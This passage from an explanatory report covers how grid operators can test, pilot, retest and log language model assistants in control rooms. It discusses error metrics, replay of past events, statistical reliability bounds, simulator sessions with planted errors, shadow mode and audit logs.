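These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A European grid operator that buys an assistant now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it has good reason to ask the supplier in writing whether the product is high-risk and why.

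## Testing an assistant before and during use

NERC's standards don't include a method for testing a language model assistant, and no regulator or grid operator appears to have published a complete procedure. But grid operators have described how they test individual tools, and nuclear plants and air traffic control have for decades tested software that advises operators. The table combines these practices into seven stages. The overall order and most of the pass criteria are inferences from the experiments and failures described so far.

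| Stage | Evidence needed to pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task and the harm of each error | A list of possible errors, the time available to catch each one and the highest rate the utility will accept | Published guidance; the accepted rates are inferred |
| 2. Measure operators without the assistant | Their missed events, false flags and decision times on known cases | Grid operator practice for time; inferred for errors |
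| 3. Replay past events | No more missed critical events than operators or existing software, on cases the model hasn't seen | Grid operators compare with existing methods; the rest is inferred |
| 4. Run sessions in a training simulator | Operators decide at least as well with the assistant as without it, and catch enough planted errors | Nuclear practice and laboratory proposals; planted errors are inferred |
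| 5. Run in shadow mode | Live results match the replay, over a set number of critical events | Air traffic control practice; inferred for grids |
| 6. Allow limited use | Error rates stay within the limits from stage 1 | Grid operator practice; the limits are inferred |
| 7. Monitor and retest after every change | Test results stay within the same limits | Grid operator advice; the retest schedule is inferred |

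### Defining the task and the baseline

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) offers utilities a framework for AI projects that starts from the consequences of failure. It attributes most failed AI projects to a poor fit between what the business needs and what the organisation can do, and fewer to the technology. For an alarm ranker, considering the consequences might lead to very different limits for two kinds of error. Ranking a nuisance alarm too high wastes a few seconds of the operator's time, so the utility might accept 20 such errors an hour. If the ranker hides an overload, a line may trip within 15 minutes, so one such error in testing could be enough to reject the ranker.

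The utility also needs to name the decision that the output will change. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a PJM project that detected unusual changes in demand as a storm crossed the region. This information gave operators no guidance on what to do, and PJM discontinued the project. One of the paper's four lessons is to begin with the end in mind.

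PJM also learned that a tool needs staff to maintain it. Volunteers with other full-time duties built a program that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It did very well in tests on some of these exchanges, but PJM ended the project because it had nobody to maintain the program. A utility therefore has little reason to start stage 2 until it knows who will do stage 7.

California ISO planned to establish a baseline of review times, according to Latitude Media. That baseline can show whether its outage-review assistant saves time, but not whether the assistant catches more problems.

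Errors are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed. To estimate this number, two analysts can review the same 300 requests separately. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 18, and 15 of these are the same. The first analyst found 15 of the second's 18 problems, or 83%. If the first analyst also found 83% of all the problems, there are about 24. Together the analysts found 23, so they probably missed one. The estimate is likely to be too low, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases. Adding a few requests with known problems helps check it.

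The utility has to collect this baseline before the assistant arrives, because operators' own skills may fade once they use it.

### Four measures and the problem with averages

The share of missed critical events is the number the assistant missed divided by the number that occurred. False flags are easiest to judge as a count per shift, because the count determines how much time operators lose. Time to a correct decision runs from when the evidence first reaches the control room until the operator gives the right instruction. The fourth measure is the share of planted wrong answers that operators catch.

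If an operator never finds the right action in three of ten scenarios, the average decision time over the other seven looks better than it should. A more informative measure is how many operators made the right decision within the time limit, such as 15 minutes for an overload.

Overall accuracy can favour the more dangerous of two assistants. Suppose both review the same 1,000 cases, of which 20 are critical.

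| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases correct, out of 980 | 975 | 955 |
| Critical cases correct, out of 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy if each critical case counts three times | 96.1% | 97.3% |

Assistant A has the better average but misses 12 of the 20 critical cases, while B misses one. EPRI's tests of power-sector knowledge give hard questions three times the weight of easy ones. Giving critical cases triple weight in this example reverses the ranking, but B leads by only about one percentage point, which hides how much worse A does on those cases. The utility should therefore report the critical cases separately. Even B's result is weak evidence, because catching 19 out of 20 supports 95% confidence only that B catches at least 78% of such cases.

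PJM tried to predict which outage tickets involved switching on new equipment. Few tickets did, so the researchers compared programs by the balance between false positives and false negatives, not by overall accuracy. PJM never put the best program into use, partly because tickets from different companies needed different preparation. Walter and colleagues say the process could have introduced bias, and PJM left the decision to people.

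An assistant that works on one company's requests may therefore fail on another's. According to Khuhro, the 2026 panel similarly recommended validating a model separately for each use and each balancing authority.

### Replaying past events

Before replaying any events, a utility can use a knowledge test to rule out weak models. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* publishes results for leading models and adds new models as they come out. EPRI runs each test three times and reports the median with a 95% confidence interval. The American Public Power Association quotes EPRI's conclusion that expert oversight "remains imperative", especially for open-ended questions.

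In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) suggest the NERC system operator exam as one benchmark, along with tests for specific uses such as contingency analysis, and independent audits. Passing the exam would by itself be weak evidence that an assistant is ready for use. New operators who pass still have to learn their own utility's grid before working a desk alone, and practice questions are easy to find online, so a model may have been trained on many of them.

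A replay tests the assistant on past events from the utility's own data. The assistant receives each alarm and measurement when it originally arrived in the event, so each answer can use only the data available by then. The utility then compares the answers with what experts agree could have been known at that moment. It should also run its existing software on the same events, because the panel advised comparing AI with established methods, and simple rules have matched or beaten language models in several published tests.

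Famous blackouts make poor test cases. The report on the 2003 blackout has been public since 2004, and a model's training data probably includes it and hundreds of articles about it. If the replay shows the Harding–Chamberlin line tripping at 15:05, the model may recall the loss of the Hanna–Juniper line instead of working it out. The result would be weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar fault.

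The utility's own search index can also reveal the answer. Suppose a storm in March led to an internal report in May that identified a stuck breaker at Birch. If the assistant searches the current index during the replay, it may find the report and name the breaker at once. The testers therefore have to restore the index, the grid model and the measurements to their state at the time of the storm. They need to take particular care with the measurements because staff sometimes correct them afterwards.

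There are several ways to limit the leak from training data:

- Use confidential events, or events that happened after the model's training ended.
- Change the names, dates and voltages, and compare the score with the score on the original version. A large drop suggests that the model remembered the original.
- Change the facts so that the right answer changes too. In one version of the Ohio events, the alarms could be working and the callers mistaken.

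Changing only the names may not be enough, because a model can still recognise a well-known sequence. The third method is the strongest, since a model that repeats the historical answer will be wrong.

California ISO's supplier created synthetic test cases for its outage assistant. These can cover problems that have never occurred on a particular grid, but they contain only the problems their writers thought of. A utility can have one group write the cases and another build the assistant, so the developers' blind spots don't carry over into the tests.

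### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose an assistant passes every trial. Its true reliability could still be below 100%, because an assistant that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. If it succeeds with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

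p = 0.05^(1/n)

Mylonas and colleagues applied this bound to the permission layer on the Greek grid. The layer blocked every unlisted tool in 590 runs, and the approval process worked in all 75 runs that tested it. Both success rates are 100%, but the table shows that they support different conclusions.

| Trials without a failure | Lower bound on reliability | Time needed at 700 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
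| 75 | 96.1% | Under 3 hours |
| 590 | 99.5% | 20 hours |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 4.3 days |
| 29,956 | 99.99% | 43 days |

For large n, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show 99.99% reliability to about 47,400, which would take 68 days.

The last column uses California ISO's rate of about 700 new outage requests a day. At that volume, outage review is one of the few control room tasks where testing could show 99.99% accuracy. But someone has to know the right answer to each request, and at 3.4 minutes per request, checking 30,000 would take about 1,700 hours. At 700 requests a day, an assistant that is right 99.99% of the time would still make an error about every two weeks.

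Most of these requests also contain no problem, so they provide little evidence of whether the assistant catches problems. If 2% contain a problem, there are 14 useful trials a day. At that rate, the assistant would have to catch every problem for about seven months to show that it catches 99.9% of them.

Large blackouts are far too rare for this method. If a region has one every ten years, a utility would need 29 blackouts, or 290 years, to show even 90% reliability. It can instead test the assistant on the more common events that lead to blackouts, such as an overload after a line trips, a lost data feed or a wrong breaker position. No realistic amount of testing can cover every unfamiliar combination of these events, which is a good reason to limit what the assistant may do unless a person or a conventional program checks it.

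#### Why repeated runs count for less

The bound assumes independent trials, but the 590 runs on the Greek grid were 118 tasks repeated five times each. If a model misunderstands a task, it will probably do so in all five runs. The tasks also overlapped, with only 87 different request texts. Mylonas and colleagues caution that related tasks aren't independent samples of live operation.

A common approximation for the number of independent trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, all 590 runs count as independent trials. If ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 140 independent trials, and the bound falls to 97.9%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 118, one per task, and the bound is 97.5%. When no run fails, ρ can't be estimated from the results, so the cautious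 choice is to count each task once.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but five new tasks give better evidence that an assistant is reliable than five runs of an old one. Similarly, in live data, a storm that produces 1,000 alarms from three faults provides about three independent trials of whether the assistant can identify a fault.

### Operators and planted errors in the simulator

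A replay tests only the software, while simulator sessions test whether operators make better decisions with it. According to Choi and colleagues, control rooms have had simulation software since the 1970s. A dispatcher training simulator can load a snapshot of the live grid and let staff try out events such as the loss of a line, with no risk to customers.

Nuclear regulators already ask for this kind of test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for new control room designs includes "integrated system validation", in which operating crews handle realistic scenarios, usually on a full-scale simulator. The developer sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and the people who run the tests are independent of the designers. Both rules would suit a grid assistant, because a project team that has spent two years on a tool may otherwise excuse a bad result.

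In the smaller control room study that Mylonas and colleagues plan, the same operators will work with and without the assistant. The study will measure whether operators notice wrong sources, how quickly they understand a situation, how many errors they make and whether their trust matches the assistant's accuracy. Half the operators should start with the assistant and half without it, since people improve with practice. No operator should see the same scenario twice.

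Testers can plant wrong recommendations, such as a redispatch that is too slow, and omissions, such as a summary that leaves out an overload. Omissions are more important to test in an alarm assistant, because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check.

Suppose 24 operators each receive one planted wrong recommendation and 18 catch it. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 57%. If the assistant gives wrong recommendations 2% of the time, operators would then act on a wrong one in 0.5% to 0.9% of cases. If operators without the assistant choose a wrong action 0.7% of the time, the test can't show whether the assistant makes the control room safer.

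The testers also need to count how often operators reject correct answers, because an operator who rejects everything catches every planted error but gets no benefit from the assistant. If the testers plant an error in every fifth answer, operators will soon check everything, which they won't do on an ordinary night shift. One or two errors spread over several sessions would be more realistic.

Airport security software tests screeners during daily work by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, then telling the screener that the image was a test. A grid operator can't safely copy this at a live desk, because someone might act on a false recommendation before the software withdraws it. Planted errors are safer in outage review, where the software could insert a fictional request with a known problem and remove it before the approval step.

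### Shadow mode and limited use

In shadow mode, the assistant runs on live data, but operators do not see its output. In Europe, developers of air traffic control tools run such trials before controllers work with a new tool. Live data contain problems that a replay may lack, such as late measurements, a failed link or a recently changed alarm format.

Reviewers judge the results by comparing the assistant's output with what the operators did. If the assistant ranked an overload 30th at 14:02 and the operator relieved it at 14:06, the assistant missed it. Other disagreements are less clear. The assistant might recommend moving 40 MW while the operator opens a breaker, and both actions might work. Reviewers can use a digital twin to simulate the action that nobody took. They shouldn't know which proposal came from the assistant. They also need to examine a sample of cases where the assistant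 and the operator agreed, because both may have been wrong.

It is better to end shadow mode after a set number of critical events than after a set number of weeks, because three months could pass without an alarm flood. If storms are seasonal, the utility has to either include a storm season in the trial or exclude storms from the assistant's permitted use.

Shadow mode can't show how operators will behave once they rely on the assistant and stop reading the full alarm list. A good result in shadow mode therefore doesn't make up for a poor catch rate in the simulator.

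Limited use starts with one task and the least authority that is useful. After testing each agent of its outage assistant separately, California ISO planned to test the agents in parallel and add them to the outage software step by step. Working in stages makes it easier to find which component caused an error, but the utility still has to test the complete system because one agent's mistake can become another's input.

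PJM recommends starting with small tools that save staff time. It gave a group of employees a chatbot that searches its public manuals and market rules, and tested it for several months. The chatbot wasn't perfect, but PJM judged that it could make staff much more productive. An error in such a tool does little harm as long as the user can check the answer in the manual.

PJM is more cautious about actions that affect customers. During a violent windstorm in 2022, it had to direct a utility to disconnect customers in advance to avoid a cascade. Its usual tools dealt with one failure and one overload at a time, but that day it had to consider 16 transmission outages and ten possible failures. Researchers later developed a method that handles several at once, and it passed their tests. PJM staff still concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

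Operators' expectations may help decide which cases to hand over. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that researchers asked experts how confident they were in a machine learning program. On average, the experts' scores predicted aspects of the program's behaviour that its own confidence scores didn't. The program wasn't a language model, but a utility could easily try the same thing by having operators mark cases where they expect the assistant to fail.

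EPRI plans to measure accuracy, trust and operational impact in pilots where member utilities use AI assistants in their operations. More trust isn't always better, so the useful result would be that operators accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Before a pilot starts, the utility should write down what would end it. For an alarm ranker, one missed overload could be enough to return it to shadow mode.

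### Retesting after changes

An assistant can get worse even if nobody changes it. Walter and colleagues call this model degradation and give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Weekday peak demand in PJM's area was 10.4% lower on average between March and May 2020, so the patterns a model had learned from normal demand were no longer reliable. A language model assistant might have a similar problem after an EMS upgrade that gives alarms new abbreviations. Dashboards can show a decline, but PJM points out that they help only if staff have time to act on it.

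The 2026 panel advised against continuously retraining the model on live data without checks, because operators would no longer be using the model the utility had tested. The panel preferred that operators report problems and developers fix them in a new version.

An assistant with a memory can also change between versions. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) says the study assistant Raphson stores lessons from earlier sessions, including procedures it has worked out and facts about particular equipment. This could save engineers from explaining the same thing twice. But one wrong lesson could affect many later studies, so the utility needs to treat the stored memory as part of the version it has tested.

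The number of stages to repeat depends on what has changed. No published standard specifies this for language model assistants, so the following schedule is inferred.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A revised procedure in the search index | Questions about that procedure |
| A new prompt, setting, tool or stored memory | The full replay |
| A new language model | The full replay, security tests and a period in shadow mode |
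| A new screen layout or style of answer | Simulator sessions with planted errors |
| A new task or more authority | Every stage, starting with the harm of each error |

A single setting can affect how often an assistant chooses the right tool. When Mylonas and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 0 to 0.7, the number of correct tool choices fell from 120 to 114 out of 124. Security tests belong in the schedule because protections don't work equally well with every model. Mylonas and colleagues cite NRT-Bench, a test that attacks language models acting as operators of a simulated nuclear plant. In that test, added guardrails helped some models more than others.

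The replay set should combine old cases with new ones. Old cases show whether a change has broken something that used to work. But if developers adjust the prompt until every old case passes, passing them no longer shows how the assistant will handle a new fault. The utility should also keep the previous version ready so that operators can return to it the same day.

### What the log should contain

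If an alarm summary leaves out an overload at 14:02 and a line trips at 14:17, investigators will want to know whether the alarm reached the assistant, whether the model omitted it, and whether the operator saw the summary. They can't determine all of this from a saved copy of the chat.

Many utilities may lack the records needed to review what an AI system did. In October, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one expert's judgement, not a survey result, but New York's utility regulator has a related concern. In September, it ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI and disclose their procedures for it, saying that the extent of AI use in their operations "remains unclear" (Utility Dive, 2026).

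Saving the question and the model's name isn't enough to reproduce an answer. As Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains, an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, configuration and policies, and the model itself may respond differently each time. A useful log therefore contains:

- the time, the user and the request exactly as the operator typed it
- everything the model received, including instructions, retrieved passages with their version numbers, and stored memory
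- the measurements used, with their times and quality flags, and the version of the grid model
- the versions of the language model, prompt and tools, and settings such as the temperature
- every tool call with its inputs and result, including calls that failed or that software blocked
- what appeared on the operator's screen, and when
- whether the operator accepted, changed, rejected or ignored the answer, and what action followed

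The Greek system logs each tool call, blocked request, approval and final answer, along with the raw data behind them. The testers scored each run from these records rather than from the model's account of what it had done. EPRI lists a record of decisions among the main design goals for Raphson.

Utilities can easily forget to record what appeared on the screen. The model may have produced a correct summary at 14:03 that the display didn't show until 14:06, or the overload may have been below the visible part of the list. Recording the operator's response is just as important, because the utility can then calculate how often people accept wrong answers in real use.

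The log of the assistant's answers will contain confidential grid data, so it needs the same access controls as the original records. Logging should also run separately from the assistant, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the other. To test the log, someone who wasn't on shift could pick ten answers at random each month and try to reconstruct them from the log alone. If the data behind any of them are missing, the utility can fix the log before it has to investigate a real failure.
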